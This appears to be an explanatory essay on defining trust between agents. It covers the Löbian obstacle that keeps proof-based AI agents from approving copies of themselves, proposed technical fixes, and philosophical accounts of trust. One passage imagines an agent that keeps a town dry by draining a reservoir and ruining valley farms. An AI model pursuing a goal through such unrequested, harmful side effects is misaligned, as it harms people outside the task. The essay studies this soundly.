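# Defining trust between agents: willing reliance, self-trust and belief in the other's reasoning

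## What does it mean to ask whether one agent trusts another?

Trust is a relation between an agent, the trustor, and another agent it depends on, the trustee. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists study trust and disagree about what it is. Researchers who work on the design of artificial agents have made one version of the question unusually precise: when would an agent that reasons by formal proof hand an important task to another agent, or to a later version of itself? The answer depends on how one defines trust, since the same agent can trust another under one definition but not under a rival one.

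Suppose that A operates the floodgates of a dam and wants to leave them to B for a month. Which gates B should open each day depends on future rain, so A can't write a timetable and has to rely on B's judgment. If B misjudges a storm, the town below the dam will flood. The question of whether A trusts B can be read in at least four ways, and the answer can be yes on one reading and no on another.

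### Four things that "trust" can name

A may believe that B will probably manage the gates well, and much of economics treats trust as nothing more than this kind of belief. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, quote Diego Gambetta's version, in which trusting someone means thinking it probable enough that they will act helpfully, or at least harmlessly, to consider cooperating with them. They also discuss the economist Oliver Williamson's argument that if trust is only a probability, the word adds nothing to talk of risk, and theorists may as well drop it. They reply that the probability alone doesn't show which beliefs produced it. Suppose A puts B's chance of success at 90 per cent. If the missing 10 per cent comes from doubts about B's skill, A can leave better instructions. If it comes from doubts about B's willingness to get up at three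 in the morning, instructions won't help, but a bonus might.

Castelfranchi and Falcone treat the degree of trust as continuous but the decision to delegate as all-or-nothing, so A either leaves the gates to B or stays. That decision also depends on what A stands to lose. Suppose that a month away with no flood is worth 1 to A, a month away with a flood is worth −20, and staying at home is worth 0. If p is the chance that B succeeds, leaving is better than staying on average only when p × 1 is greater than (1 − p) × 20, which means that p must be above 20/21, or about 95 per cent. If A puts p at 90 per cent, A stays. If a flood were worth only −5, the threshold would drop to 5/6, or about 83 per cent, and A would leave with the same opinion of B. (Castelfranchi and Falcone also allow for a personal tolerance of risk, which moves the threshold again.) A's belief about B therefore doesn't settle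 the decision, and we can't infer the belief from the decision either, since A might rely on B only because an employer ordered A to leave.

Most philosophers instead treat trust as an attitude. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, most of them take it to be reliance "plus some extra factor", in Katherine Hawley's phrase, but they disagree about the factor. Annette Baier's proposal is based on betrayal. A person who fails someone's trust can betray them, whereas an alarm clock that fails can only disappoint its owner. Monitoring can also distinguish trust from reliance. If A telephones B every hour and installs a camera over the gates, A still relies on B, but past some point has stopped trusting B. *The Many Facets of Trust*, by Baratella, Amaral and colleagues, defines trust as an attitude of counting on the trustee to act in ways that serve the trustor's goals.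 Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* argues for a further form of trust, which consists in no longer asking whether something will do its job. The trustee need not be an agent, so a climber can trust a rope in this sense.

Paul Faulkner holds that the trust in "A trusts B to do X" is a hybrid of attitude and action. Noonan replies, in *No Trust is Hybrid*, that no form of trust combines the two.

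Trustworthiness, by contrast, is a feature of B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes it from trust for good reason, because A can have excellent evidence for trusting B when B is about to fail. B may also be guaranteed to do everything right while A has no way to establish this, and mathematical logic has the most to offer in this second case.

### Three answers

Morgan Rogers and Abram Demski disagreed about how to define trust in the comments on Rogers's essay *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* (2021), posted on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI alignment researchers write. Demski defended *willing reliance*, under which A trusts B when A freely chooses to let B carry out a task whose failure would harm A badly. Rogers replied that any good definition must be *reflexive*, meaning that under it an agent trusts itself. An older definition in this literature is *belief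 in the other's reasoning*. Rogers finds it in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, where on Rogers's reading A trusts B if A can formally prove that B's conclusions will be true. LessWrong's wiki entry on agents that build copies of themselves explains trust in the same way.

Willing reliance defines trust as A's decision to rely on B. Belief in the other's reasoning defines it as a belief A holds about B's reasoning. This second definition is very demanding because it requires a proof, so 90 per cent confidence is not enough. Reflexivity, the requirement that an agent trust itself, is a test for definitions of trust, and many quite different definitions could pass it.

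None of the three definitions mentions goodwill or betrayal, so they are close to what the philosopher Karen Jones calls risk-assessment views, on which a trustor relies on someone whenever the risk looks low, whatever the trustee's motive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics fault such views for failing to distinguish trust from mere reliance. That seems a serious fault in an account of friendship, but it is less clear that it matters in the dam example, where B's failure floods the town whether or not A is entitled to feel betrayed.

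### Proof, provability and soundness

Rogers and Demski conduct their argument in the vocabulary of mathematical logic, of which a reader needs only a little.

A *formal system* consists of a precise language, a set of axioms and rules of inference for deriving new sentences from old ones. The standard example is Peano Arithmetic, whose axioms describe the whole numbers with addition and multiplication. A *proof* in a formal system L is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by a rule. A simple program can check a proof line by line. L *proves* a sentence φ if there is a proof of φ in L.

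Sentences about numbers can also describe proofs. Kurt Gödel showed how to assign a code number to every formula and every proof, so that "there is a proof of φ in L" becomes a claim that a number with certain arithmetical properties exists. L can express that claim, which logicians write as □φ. □φ is a sentence in the language of L, and L may or may not be able to prove it. It is easy to confuse this sentence with the fact that L proves φ, which is a fact about L that one can learn by finding a proof.

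L is *consistent* if it never proves a contradiction (written ⊥), and *sound* if everything it proves is true. Soundness is the stronger property. A sound system cannot prove a contradiction, because contradictions are never true, but a consistent system can still prove many false statements. Rogers gives the example of a chess-playing agent whose rules for chess leave out castling. Its reasoning can be consistent, but it will still draw false conclusions about positions in which its opponent may castle. The example also shows that soundness depends on what the symbols stand for, since examining the agent's axioms and rules alone would not reveal that they misdescribe chess.

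For A at the dam, soundness is the property that counts. If B opens gate 3 because B has proved "opening gate 3 tonight keeps the town dry", A needs that sentence to be true. And since A cannot foresee which sentence B will prove, A would like an assurance that covers all of them. This is the *soundness schema*:

□φ → φ, for every sentence φ

or, in words, if φ is provable in L, then φ is true. It is a schema, an infinite list with one entry for each φ, because by a theorem of Alfred Tarski's a system like L cannot define truth for its own sentences and so cannot pack the whole list into the single sentence "everything L proves is true".

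Can L prove its own soundness schema? Gödel's second incompleteness theorem (1931) gives the answer. Let L be any consistent system whose axioms a program could list and which contains a modest amount of arithmetic, as Peano Arithmetic does. Then L does not prove its own consistency, which is the sentence ¬□⊥. The rest takes two lines:

1. Let φ be ⊥. The schema then includes □⊥ → ⊥, and because ⊥ is false, that is only another way of writing ¬□⊥, "L proves no contradiction".
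2. So if L proved its whole soundness schema it would prove its own consistency, and by Gödel's theorem no consistent system of this kind does.

The same theorem gives another example of a consistent but unsound system. If Peano Arithmetic is consistent, then the statement "Peano Arithmetic is inconsistent" is false, but Peano Arithmetic cannot refute it. Adding that statement as an axiom therefore produces a consistent system that proves something false.

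The two-line argument excludes only one entry in the list, the one for ⊥, which A doesn't need. *Löb's theorem*, which Martin Löb published in 1955, excludes the entry for every sentence that L doesn't already prove. If L proves □φ → φ, then L already proves φ. So leaving out the entry for ⊥ isn't enough to let L prove □φ → φ for all the useful sentences about gates and rainfall. L can itself prove the theorem as a single formula, □(□φ → φ) → □φ.

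The theorem follows from Gödel's second theorem in a few steps. Suppose that L proves □φ → φ, and form a larger system by adding ¬φ to L as an axiom. The larger system proves ¬□φ, "L has no proof of φ". Adding ¬φ to L produces a contradiction exactly when L proves φ. The larger system can prove this equivalence too, so from ¬□φ it derives its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem it must then be inconsistent, which means that L proves φ.

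The converse is trivial, because once L has proved φ, it can also prove that any sentence implies φ. L can therefore prove the instances of the soundness schema for exactly the sentences it proves anyway. It cannot prove in advance that a sentence it has not settled is true if provable, so it cannot establish in general that whatever B may prove next week about a storm that has not yet formed will be true.

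These theorems limit what L can prove about itself, but they do not suggest that L is unsound. Almost every mathematician takes Peano Arithmetic to be sound. The theorems therefore affect two of the four senses of "trust" differently. B may be a completely trustworthy reasoner, but A, reasoning in the same system, still cannot prove it. The difficulty also arises outside arithmetic. Game theorists and philosophers model rational agents with logics of knowledge and belief, and Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, finds the same difficulty in the most popular axioms for these logics once the agents can reflect in a certain way.

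### Why the test case is an agent's own later self

A *successor* is an agent that another agent builds or becomes. In Rogers's essay, A builds B, but Rogers notes that the same problem arises when an agent reasons about its own future behaviour. *Seeking Collaborators*, a project description on the Alignment Forum, notes that theorists usually imagine predecessor and successor as one agent at two times. It offers "when can one intelligence trust another?" as a slightly broader form of the same question.

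This case is appealing partly because no agent with plans can avoid it. Even without B at the dam, if A resolves in the morning to watch the gates until midnight, A leaves the evening's decisions to its later self. That later self will have seen rain that the morning's A has not, and may reason from it in ways the morning's A did not foresee.

Using an exact copy of A also controls for differences between the agents. A may hesitate to rely on a stranger because of the stranger's motives or lack of skill, but the copy has the same goals, skill, axioms and rules as A. If A is satisfied with its own goals and abilities but still doesn't trust the copy under some definition, then either the definition is flawed, as Rogers argues, or A's reasoning is, as Demski argues.

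People are a poor guide to self-trust because they get tired, forget things and change their minds about what they want, so it may be sensible for someone to lock the whisky away from themselves for the evening. Theorists stipulate an exact copy to exclude these reasons for distrust. Most philosophers of trust, however, do not start with self-trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes trust between people as the model, and reports that most would count self-trust as coherent only if it shares important features with that model. Someone who thinks trust requires the possibility of betrayal may therefore not be much troubled by a definition that gives strange results for copies.

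*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) recounts that the first designs theorists studied for agents that can rewrite themselves were agents that must prove their actions meet some criterion. In its simplest form, such an agent cannot approve in advance even a successor identical to itself, a result theorists call the Löbian obstacle. This is surprising because a copy should be the easiest successor to accept, and one would expect any reasonable design to accept it.

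## Why can an agent that acts only on proofs not rely on its own copy?

A *naive logical agent* performs an action only when it has proved, in one fixed formal system, that the action will achieve its goal. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) ask whether such an agent would build another of the same kind. A property of an agent *tiles* when the agent has no motive to remove it from its successors, and in the simplest set-up, acting only on proofs does not tile.

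The paper's announcement on LessWrong, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, describes the paper's agents as very far from any realistic AI and gives a fairly narrow reason for studying them. An agent that rewrites itself many times, and only tests each new version, takes a new risk with every rewrite. If each rewrite carries an independent 1 per cent chance of a ruinous flaw, the chance that 100 rewrites all go well is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. Proofs add no such risk if the axioms are true. The axioms may be false, but the agent takes that risk only once.

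Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, objects that a proof about the world depends on assumptions about the world, and that these are as arbitrary as the starting probabilities in a statistical forecast. On this view, a proof that the town will stay dry is no more reliable than a good forecast. That seems right about rainfall, but it doesn't answer the argument about repeated rewrites, because if A's assumptions about rain are wrong, they are equally wrong for all its successors, and handing over to the next version adds no new error. Hibbard also thinks that requiring logical certainty makes an agent too inefficient to behave intelligently, which may well be true of any agent one could build. The difficulty that follows arises even for an agent with unlimited time to think.

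### From B's proofs to A's approval

Let A reason in a system T and B in a system T′. Both want the sentence G, "the town stays dry all month", to be true. A takes an action b only if T proves b → G, meaning that if b happens, then G comes about. B takes an action c only if T′ proves c → G. A is considering handing the gates to B. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff make A's decision as easy as possible by assuming that the environment is deterministic and fully known, and that A can read B's program.

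1. From B's program A can see that B acts only on proofs. So T proves, for every action c, that if B does c then □′(c → G), where □′ means "T′ proves".
2. To approve B, A has to show that G will come about whichever c B chooses.
3. To get there from step 1, A needs □′(c → G) → (c → G) for every c that B might choose. These are entries in the soundness schema for T′.
4. If B is a copy of A, then T′ is T. By Löb's theorem, T proves one of these entries only if T already proves c → G.

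So step 1 does not help A. A knows that B will act only on proofs, but can use this knowledge only for actions that T can prove good without it.

A has to consider every action on the list, even though B will never choose most of them, because A can't prove that B won't. Suppose that c is dynamiting the dam. To rule out c, A would have to prove in T that T doesn't prove that c keeps the town dry. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, so a proof that T fails to prove some particular sentence would also be a proof that T is consistent, and by Gödel's second theorem T has no such proof. A can't show that dynamiting the dam would be harmless either, so it stays at home.

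Replacing Peano Arithmetic with another standard system doesn't help. Ahrenbach explains that Löb's theorem holds for any system that can form sentences about their own provability and meets three modest conditions. First, if the system proves a statement, it can prove that it proves it. Second, if it proves an implication and the "if" part, it proves the "then" part, and it can prove this about itself. Third, □φ implies □□φ. Ahrenbach weakens the logic and offers two systems of knowledge and belief that avoid the obstacle. Most work that builds on Yudkowsky and Herreshoff keeps the three conditions and looks for something weaker than the full soundness schema that would still let A approve B.

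### Proofs that A has not yet seen

A can act on B's recommendation to open gate 3 if B also sends the proof, which A can check line by line. Because both agents reason in T, A then has its own proof that opening gate 3 achieves G, so its rule permits the action and it does not need the soundness schema.

If B reports only that a proof of φ exists, then even if A can establish beyond doubt that the report is correct, A has □φ but not φ. It can't act on φ until it finds a proof itself. Since a proof exists, A will eventually find one, but by then it will have repeated B's work. The Löbian obstacle therefore concerns proofs that A has not yet seen, and A meets it whenever it has to approve B before B has done its reasoning.

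It would be impractical for A to check every proof before B acts. If the dam has three gates, each either open or shut, there are eight possible settings a day and 8³⁰, or about 10²⁷, possible schedules for a month. A would have to work out B's response to everything that might happen, and would then hardly need B. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff rule out this approach with what they call the *Vingean principle*, after Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist who remarked on the difficulty of writing characters more intelligent than their author. The principle is that an agent should be able to approve a successor without predicting exactly what the successor will do. For example, the programmers of a strong chess computer can't predict its moves, or they would play as well as it does, but they can have good reason to expect it to win.

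The principle matters most when the successor improves on its predecessor. We can think of a logical agent as having two parts, a *suggester* that comes up with actions and a *verifier* that checks the proofs. B's suggester might be far better than A's and use methods that A doesn't understand. A could still rely on B if every suggestion had to pass the same verifier and A could prove that whatever passes is true. A can't prove this, so the obstacle lies entirely in the verifier.

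### What happens if each successor uses a weaker system?

By Löb's theorem, T can't prove its own soundness schema, but some stronger systems can prove it for T. So let T0 be Peano Arithmetic, let T1 be T0 with the soundness schema for T0 added as axioms, and build T2 from T1 and T3 from T2 in the same way. If Peano Arithmetic is sound, all of these systems are sound.

Suppose that A takes charge of the dam on Monday, reasoning in T3, and has to approve a successor each day for the day after (its own later self will do). It can't approve a successor that reasons in T3. But T3 contains the soundness schema for T2, so step 3 of the derivation goes through for a successor that reasons in T2, and A approves that one for Tuesday. Tuesday's agent approves a successor in T1 for Wednesday, and Wednesday's agent approves one in T0 for Thursday. Thursday's agent can still operate the gates, because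 it can act on any proof that it finds itself. It can't approve a successor for Friday that acts on unseen proofs in T0, and the line ends there. (Peano Arithmetic does prove the soundness of some weaker fragments of itself, so one could squeeze out a little more time with ever poorer arithmetic.)

Starting at a higher level only delays the end. An agent that begins in T1000 gets 1,000 successors. A system defined above all the finite levels can prove the soundness of T0, T1, T2 and so on without limit, but the first successor must still reason in one particular level, and the countdown starts from that level's number. This is a problem for an agent that expects to improve itself indefinitely. It is even stranger for a person-like agent, which would lose a level every time it made a plan for the next day.

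The weakening is unavoidable on this scheme. If T proves the soundness schema for T′, then T proves everything that T′ proves. T also proves that T′ is consistent, which T′ can't prove, so T′ is strictly weaker. Hibbard states the result for consistency instead of soundness, saying that an agent can prove its successor's system consistent only if that system proves less than its own. This isn't quite right, because Peano Arithmetic plus the axiom "Peano Arithmetic is consistent" can prove the consistency of Peano Arithmetic plus the axiom "Peano Arithmetic is inconsistent", even though the second system proves something that the first refutes.

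### A smaller model of the same problem

The dam example includes details that the logic doesn't need. *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* (2017), by the LessWrong user cousin_it, reduces the problem to a game in which someone asks a program X either whether it would like some chocolate or whether it accepts a program Y as its successor, given Y's source code. X loses in one step if it refuses the chocolate, in two steps if it accepts a program that refuses the chocolate, and so on. A program wins if it can never lose in any number of steps. Taking the chocolate, which is easy, stands in for keeping the town dry, so the only hard part is choosing a successor.

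A program that takes the chocolate and accepts only programs with exactly its own source code is a winner. But it would not accept a copy of itself with a renamed variable, let alone an improved version.

The counterpart of the naive logical agent, X, takes the chocolate and accepts Y if Peano Arithmetic proves that Y is a winner. If Peano Arithmetic is sound, X is a winner too, but it does not accept itself. Let N be a program that refuses the chocolate. If Peano Arithmetic proved that X is a winner, it would prove that X never accepts N, and therefore that "N is a winner" has no proof. As with the dynamite, proving that a statement is unprovable would prove that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. Peano Arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove that X is a winner.

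Requiring a proof that Y is a winner may be too strict, but a weaker test that cousin_it considers makes X accept every program. Under this test, X accepts Y exactly when Peano Arithmetic proves the sentence σ, "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner". When Y is X itself, σ is trivial, so X accepts its copy. For any other Y, suppose σ is provable. Then X accepts Y, so by the definition of a winner, if X is a winner, Y is one too, which is what σ states. This argument can be formalized in Peano Arithmetic, which therefore proves □σ → σ. By Löb's theorem, which kept the first program from accepting even itself, Peano Arithmetic then proves σ. X therefore accepts every Y, including the program N that refuses the chocolate.

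### Parametric polymorphism

Benya Fallenstein's *parametric polymorphism*, one of the repairs in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper, keeps the idea of a descending chain but gives every agent the same system. The system, T_κ, is Peano Arithmetic with an extra symbol κ, which stands for some whole number that the axioms leave open. It also has new axioms:

κ > 0 → (□φ(κ) → φ(κ − 1)), for every formula φ

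where □ now means "T_κ proves". In words, if T_κ proves something about κ, then the same thing is true of the number just below κ, provided that there is one.

We can check that these axioms are safe by working up from κ = 0. If κ is 0, they add nothing, so T_κ proves nothing false. If κ is 1, they require only that whatever T_κ proves is true when κ is 0, which we have just shown. If κ is 2, they require only that it is true when κ is 1, and so on. Everything T_κ proves is therefore true whatever number κ stands for. Löb's theorem does no damage because T_κ's axioms about its own proofs apply only when κ is greater than 0, and T_κ can't prove that κ is greater than 0.

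In the chocolate game, let X take the chocolate and accept Y if T_κ proves that Y cannot lose within κ steps. Then X accepts a copy of itself, because T_κ proves that X cannot lose within κ steps. X takes the chocolate, so it doesn't lose at the first step. If it accepts some Y, then T_κ proves that Y cannot lose within κ steps, and the new axioms then imply that Y cannot lose within κ − 1 steps. (If κ is 0 there is nothing to show.) A loss by Y becomes a loss for X one step later, so X cannot lose within κ steps. This whole argument can be carried out in T_κ. The copy also reasons in T_κ, so X can accept it without requiring it to use a weaker theory.

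The change in the action rule has drawbacks. X has proved that its copy is safe for κ steps, but it doesn't know how many steps that is. Someone outside the system can see that the theorem holds for every value of κ and conclude that X never loses, but X can't draw this conclusion. If X's builders told it that κ is 3, X would be back in the descending chain. The goal must also be one that can be broken into steps, such as "the town stays dry", and some other goals may not fit this form.

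Agents of this general kind also need an environment with suitable properties. In 2014, Fallenstein and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) showed that certain proof-based agents do tile in environments about which they can prove some basic "nice properties". In a technical report introduced in MIRI's *New report* (2014), Soares then translated the proof into causal graphs, diagrams that show which events influence which others, and showed that graphs with a particular structure have the required properties. His agents are *meliorizers*, which depart from a default plan only for a provable improvement. Even with this result, an agent must prove a good deal about its environment before it can rely on anyone.

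Researchers at MIRI also found a way to make the descending chain endless. In their sequence of systems S0, S1, S2, ..., each Sₙ includes the assumption that whatever Sₙ₊₁ proves is true, unless the number n encodes a proof of a contradiction in standard set theory. Checking this for any particular n is a finite calculation, so each system can rule out the exception and then rely on the next system's proofs. The systems grow weaker, but no agent ever reaches the last of them. The assumption covers only claims of the form "no number has such-and-such a checkable property", which is enough for "no day ever brings a flood". The method also depends on the consistency of set theory, which has no obvious connection to floodgates. It is an ingenious demonstration that an endless chain is possible, but it is hard to believe that a sensible agent would reason this way for any other purpose.

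### Asking for less than a proof of success

Another approach keeps the logic and changes what A has to prove about B. After the failure with σ, cousin_it proposes a program X that takes the chocolate and accepts a program Y if Peano Arithmetic proves that Y can't lose in fewer steps than X. X trivially passes its own test. Induction on the number of steps shows that X is a winner. X can't lose in one step, because it takes the chocolate. If Peano Arithmetic is sound, no Y that X accepts can lose in one step either, so X can't lose in two steps. Then Y can't lose in two steps, and so on.

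The condition "as long as Peano Arithmetic is sound" is an assumption made by the reader of the proof. X can accept its copy without it, and for the usual reason Peano Arithmetic still doesn't prove that X is a winner. X accepts a successor that it can't prove to be good because the successor is no worse than X. This is fine if X is a winner. But if X's builders had made a mistake that caused it to lose after ten steps, the same test would accept any successor that also lasted ten steps.

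Payor (2025), in *Working through a small tiling result*, gets further in the same game with a smaller change. A program is *good* if it takes the chocolate and accepts only good programs. If a bot accepts Y when its theory T proves that Y is good, it runs into the Löbian obstacle, for the reason already given. Payor instead calls a program *good\** if it takes the chocolate and, for every Y that it accepts, T proves that Y is good\*. This definition refers to itself only inside "T proves", and logic has standard methods for constructing sentences of that sort.

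Now let the bot accept Y when T proves that Y is good\*. This bot is itself good\*, because it takes the chocolate and its rule ensures that T proves every Y it accepts is good\*. T can prove both of these facts without appealing to its own soundness, so the bot accepts its copy. It also accepts every program that the earlier bot accepted. One commenter suspected that several properties might fit the definition of good\*, so that bots built on different ones would reject each other, but withdrew the objection because any two such properties are provably equivalent by Löb's theorem.

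Payor changes when a proof has to be available. The first bot has to establish, in one proof of some fixed length, that all future proofs of any length are trustworthy. The second only has to establish that whenever a successor comes along, a proof about that successor will come with it. Payor suspects that this difference is the source of the trouble in Löb's theorem, but admits to having no clear explanation of why. Payor also notes that another LessWrong user had the underlying idea 13 years earlier.

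Good\* matters only because it leads to chocolate, and that step requires T to be sound. If T is sound, then any program that T proves to be good\* is good\*, so it takes the chocolate, as does every program it accepts, every program those accept, and so on. Although we can make this argument about the bot, the bot can't make it about itself.

Payor also gives an example where this gap matters. A second program is the same as the bot, except that it accepts Y when T proves that T proves that Y is good\*. If T is sound, the extra layer makes no difference and the second program is just as safe. But to accept it, the bot would have to prove that whenever T proves "T proves that Y is good\*", T also proves that Y is good\*, and this is again the soundness schema. The bot therefore rejects the second program, because although it can rely on its own copy, it can't prove that what the copy proves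 is true.

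## Is trust the willingness to rely on another for critical tasks?

Demski says that A trusts B when "A willingly relies on B to perform mission-critical tasks". Every program in the chocolate game has to make this kind of decision when it chooses which other programs to accept as successors. Demski gave his definition in reply to Rogers, who had argued that A can trust the proofs B produces and had set aside, as a separate problem, whether B will do what it has promised. Demski thinks that separate problem is the one that matters. He wants an agent that can decide to hand a critical task to another agent, because that is what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff were studying.

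Demski therefore keeps the definition even when an agent design fails to meet it. A naive logical agent won't leave a critical task to its own copy, so by this definition it doesn't trust its copy. Demski blames the agent's design for this, though he later had doubts about insisting on the definition.

### Willingness, reliance and stakes

Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) gives an example of unwilling reliance. After someone deliberately poisons food in the local shop, the customers keep buying there because they have no choice. They still rely on the shop but no longer trust it.

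Relying on B is also more than predicting what B will do. A hydrologist in the next valley may be quite sure that B will keep the town dry, but none of the hydrologist's plans depend on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Richard Holton's view that relying on something means planning on its happening, which one can do despite doubts. On this view, A relies on B by going away with nobody else at the gates, even if A is only 96 per cent sure of B. Predictability may even be a reason not to rely on someone. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, give the example of a boss who always punishes whoever brings bad news. The staff can predict the punishment, so they keep bad news to themselves.

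The words "mission-critical" bring in the stakes. In the dam example, a flood that cost A 20 put the threshold for relying on B at about 95 per cent, and the same calculation works for any stakes. If a success is worth 1 to A, a failure −L and declining 0, relying on B pays on average when B's chance of success, p, satisfies

p > L/(1 + L)

The threshold is 0.5 for L = 1, 0.9 for L = 9 and 0.99 for L = 99. If A lets B choose where they have lunch, and a bad lunch is about as bad as a good one is good, we learn only that A thinks B is more likely than not to choose well. But if A leaves B a task with L = 99, and A is choosing sensibly, A must think B is more than 99 per cent likely to succeed. We learn very little about A's opinion of B from A's reliance on B for trivial tasks, which is a good reason to leave such tasks out of the definition.

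The same inequality determines which tasks A will leave to B. With p fixed, A relies on B only when L is below p/(1 − p), which is 19 for p = 0.95. So if B is equally reliable all year, A might leave B the gates in the dry season, when the loss from a mistake is 10, and take them back for the autumn storms, when it is 50. "A trusts B" is therefore incomplete without saying what A trusts B with, and Baier likewise analyses trust as a relation between A, B and some valued thing C. Only an agent that is certain of B would rely on B however high the stakes. In this respect, a naive logical agent, which requires a proof before it acts, treats every failure as an infinite loss.

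We can also use the calculation to make "willingly" more precise. I set the value of declining at 0, but when reliance is forced, declining has a negative value. Suppose that A has fallen ill, B is the only person available, and leaving the gates unattended has a value of −50 for A. The threshold then falls to (L − 50)/(1 + L), which is 0.49 when L = 99, so A will leave the dam to B even if A gives B only an even chance of success. Nobody ordered A to do this, but it would be strange to call it trust. One way to exclude such cases is to count reliance as willing only if A would still rely on B when declining had a value of 0. At even odds and L = 99, A would not.

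Sometimes the trustor gains something beyond the task itself. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example of *therapeutic trust*, parents lend a teenager the family car in the hope of making the teenager more responsible, though they believe the teenager may well abuse their trust. Suppose the parents put the chance of a safe return at 0.8, and L is 9. The loan by itself is worth 0.8 − 1.8 = −1, but if they value the lesson at 2, they will still lend the car. Demski's definition counts this as trust because the parents willingly rely on the teenager for something that matters to them, whereas a definition that required them to be confident of the car's safe return would not.

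### Vulnerability, with and without consent

The definition closest to willing reliance comes from research on organizations. Mayer and colleagues define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, based on the expectation that the other party will do something that is important to the trustor. This willingness must not depend on being able to monitor or control the other party. Being vulnerable means having something important to lose, so this definition also includes high stakes.

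The two definitions give different answers when a third party would punish the trustee for failing. Suppose an inspector visits the dam every morning and will have B jailed for any carelessness. A thinks B is lazy but expects fear of the inspector to keep B awake, and goes on holiday. A willingly relies on B. Mayer and colleagues discuss an employee who works with a coworker only because a powerful manager would punish the coworker for doing any harm. They call this cooperation without trust, because the employee sees little risk in it. Whether A trusts B in their sense depends on whether A would still go on holiday without the inspector.

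Mayer and colleagues also distinguish being willing to take a risk from actually taking it. If A would leave B in charge during a holiday but never takes one, A trusts B by their definition, but Demski's definition, read literally, requires A to hand the task over. I don't think this difference matters much, because a program in the chocolate game has a fixed answer for every possible successor, including those it is never offered, and we can treat that answer as its willingness.

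In the LessWrong post *On Trust*, John Wentworth finds the phrase "I decided to trust her" odd, because beliefs should follow from evidence and leave nothing to decide. His best guess is that trust works like an implicit contract. Alice commits to telling the truth, you commit to believing her, and if her claim is false, you will probably punish her somehow. He has little use for such contracts. Many people can't keep their side even when they mean to, and someone who discovers she was wrong has a reason to hide it. He prefers to ask what process led Alice to make the claim, and whether that process tends to produce true claims.

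If trust is willing reliance, the phrase isn't odd. The evidence settles A's estimate of B, but A still has to decide whether to leave the gates to B. A commenter on the post similarly argues that someone who is 95 per cent sure of another person can choose a plan that works in those 95 cases out of 100, or one that guards against the other five. This kind of reliance doesn't require a contract. A may leave the dam to B after studying B's record, without intending to punish anyone if it floods. Conversely, you might believe Alice about a film's starting time and be annoyed with her if she is wrong, which fits the contract but involves no critical task.

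Another commenter offers a definition from security engineering, in which a *trusted component* is one that can violate the system's security guarantees. In this sense, saying that Alice is trusted to guard the cookie jar means that she could leave it unguarded. This doesn't require anyone's consent. Suppose the firm that installed the gate motors secretly kept a remote login. The firm could flood the town, so an engineer would call it trusted, even though A has never willingly relied on it. This definition helps to list everyone who could cause a disaster, including people A has never heard of. The commenter suspects that the everyday word "trust" conflates giving someone this power with being comfortable that they have it.

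### Good will and good incentives

Baier holds that trusting people means relying on their good will, whereas one can merely rely on their habits, fears or greed. Kant's neighbours, for example, merely relied on him when they used his regular habits as a clock. As a first approximation, Baier describes trust as accepting that others could harm us through ill will, or a lack of good will, without expecting them to.

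Now suppose that B can't stand A but lives just below the dam. A lets B run the gates because B won't flood B's own house. This is willing reliance for a critical task, but on Baier's account it isn't trust. Baier also allows that trust can be unconscious. A passenger who falls asleep on a train trusts the strangers nearby not to take advantage of her, but if she never thought about them, it is hard to say that she chose to rely on them.

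Good will is a demanding condition for trust. Nguyen cites Onora O'Neill's observation that we may trust a doctor simply for being professional, without expecting good will, and reports that most theorists have since dropped Baier's emphasis on it. Defining trust as willing reliance covers the doctor, because we can willingly rely on someone without expecting their good will.

Another part of Baier's account seems to me more important for delegation. Someone we trust usually has some discretion over how to look after what we leave with them, and can fail us by taking on too much. Her example is a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better in purple and starts painting it. This is untrustworthy, however kind the babysitter's intentions. Similarly, in the dam example, B could achieve the goal "the town stays dry all month" by draining the reservoir on the first day, which would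 ruin every farm in the valley. A may be right to rely on B to keep the town dry but wrong to rely on B for everything else A cares about. Anyone who applies Demski's definition therefore has to describe the task carefully, including what B should leave alone.

Yamagishi and Yamagishi's *Trust and commitment in the United States and Japan* (1994) distinguishes trust from assurance. According to UBC Sauder's *Trust in People*, which describes their questionnaire, they define trust as an "expectation of goodwill and benign intent". Assurance is the expectation that people will behave well because of their incentives. If B will lose a large bond if there is a flood, A may have assurance without trust and still willingly rely on B.

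A survey of 1,136 people in Japan and 501 in the United States found that the Americans were more trusting of other people in general, while the Japanese saw more use in dealing with others through personal relations. These answers don't show which group relies on others more for critical tasks. A manager in Osaka who has left the accounts to the same partner for twenty years willingly relies on that partner, whatever the manager thinks of people in general. In two experiments reported in *Uncertainty, trust, and commitment formation in the United States and Japan*, Yamagishi, Cook and Watabe found that uncertainty made people more likely to commit themselves to particular partners, and that people with high general trust did this less often than people with low general trust. General trust therefore seems related to whom people are prepared to deal with in the first place. Defining trust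 as willing reliance leaves this out, because willing reliance is a relation between two particular agents.

### Trust as no longer checking

Nguyen observes that we usually walk on firm ground without considering whether it will hold. On a muddy field full of gopher holes, we examine each step and don't yet trust the mud even when we put our full weight on it. Willing reliance doesn't distinguish these cases if we chose to cross the field, because we then rely willingly on the ground in both. Similarly, a climber who inspects the rope before every climb and then hangs from it willingly relies on it, but doesn't trust it in Nguyen's sense until they stop questioning it. Nguyen takes this unquestioning attitude to be a disposition, so it comes in degrees and can survive an occasional doubt. It can also result from careful thought, as when an agent spends a year proving that B is safe and then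 never questions it again.

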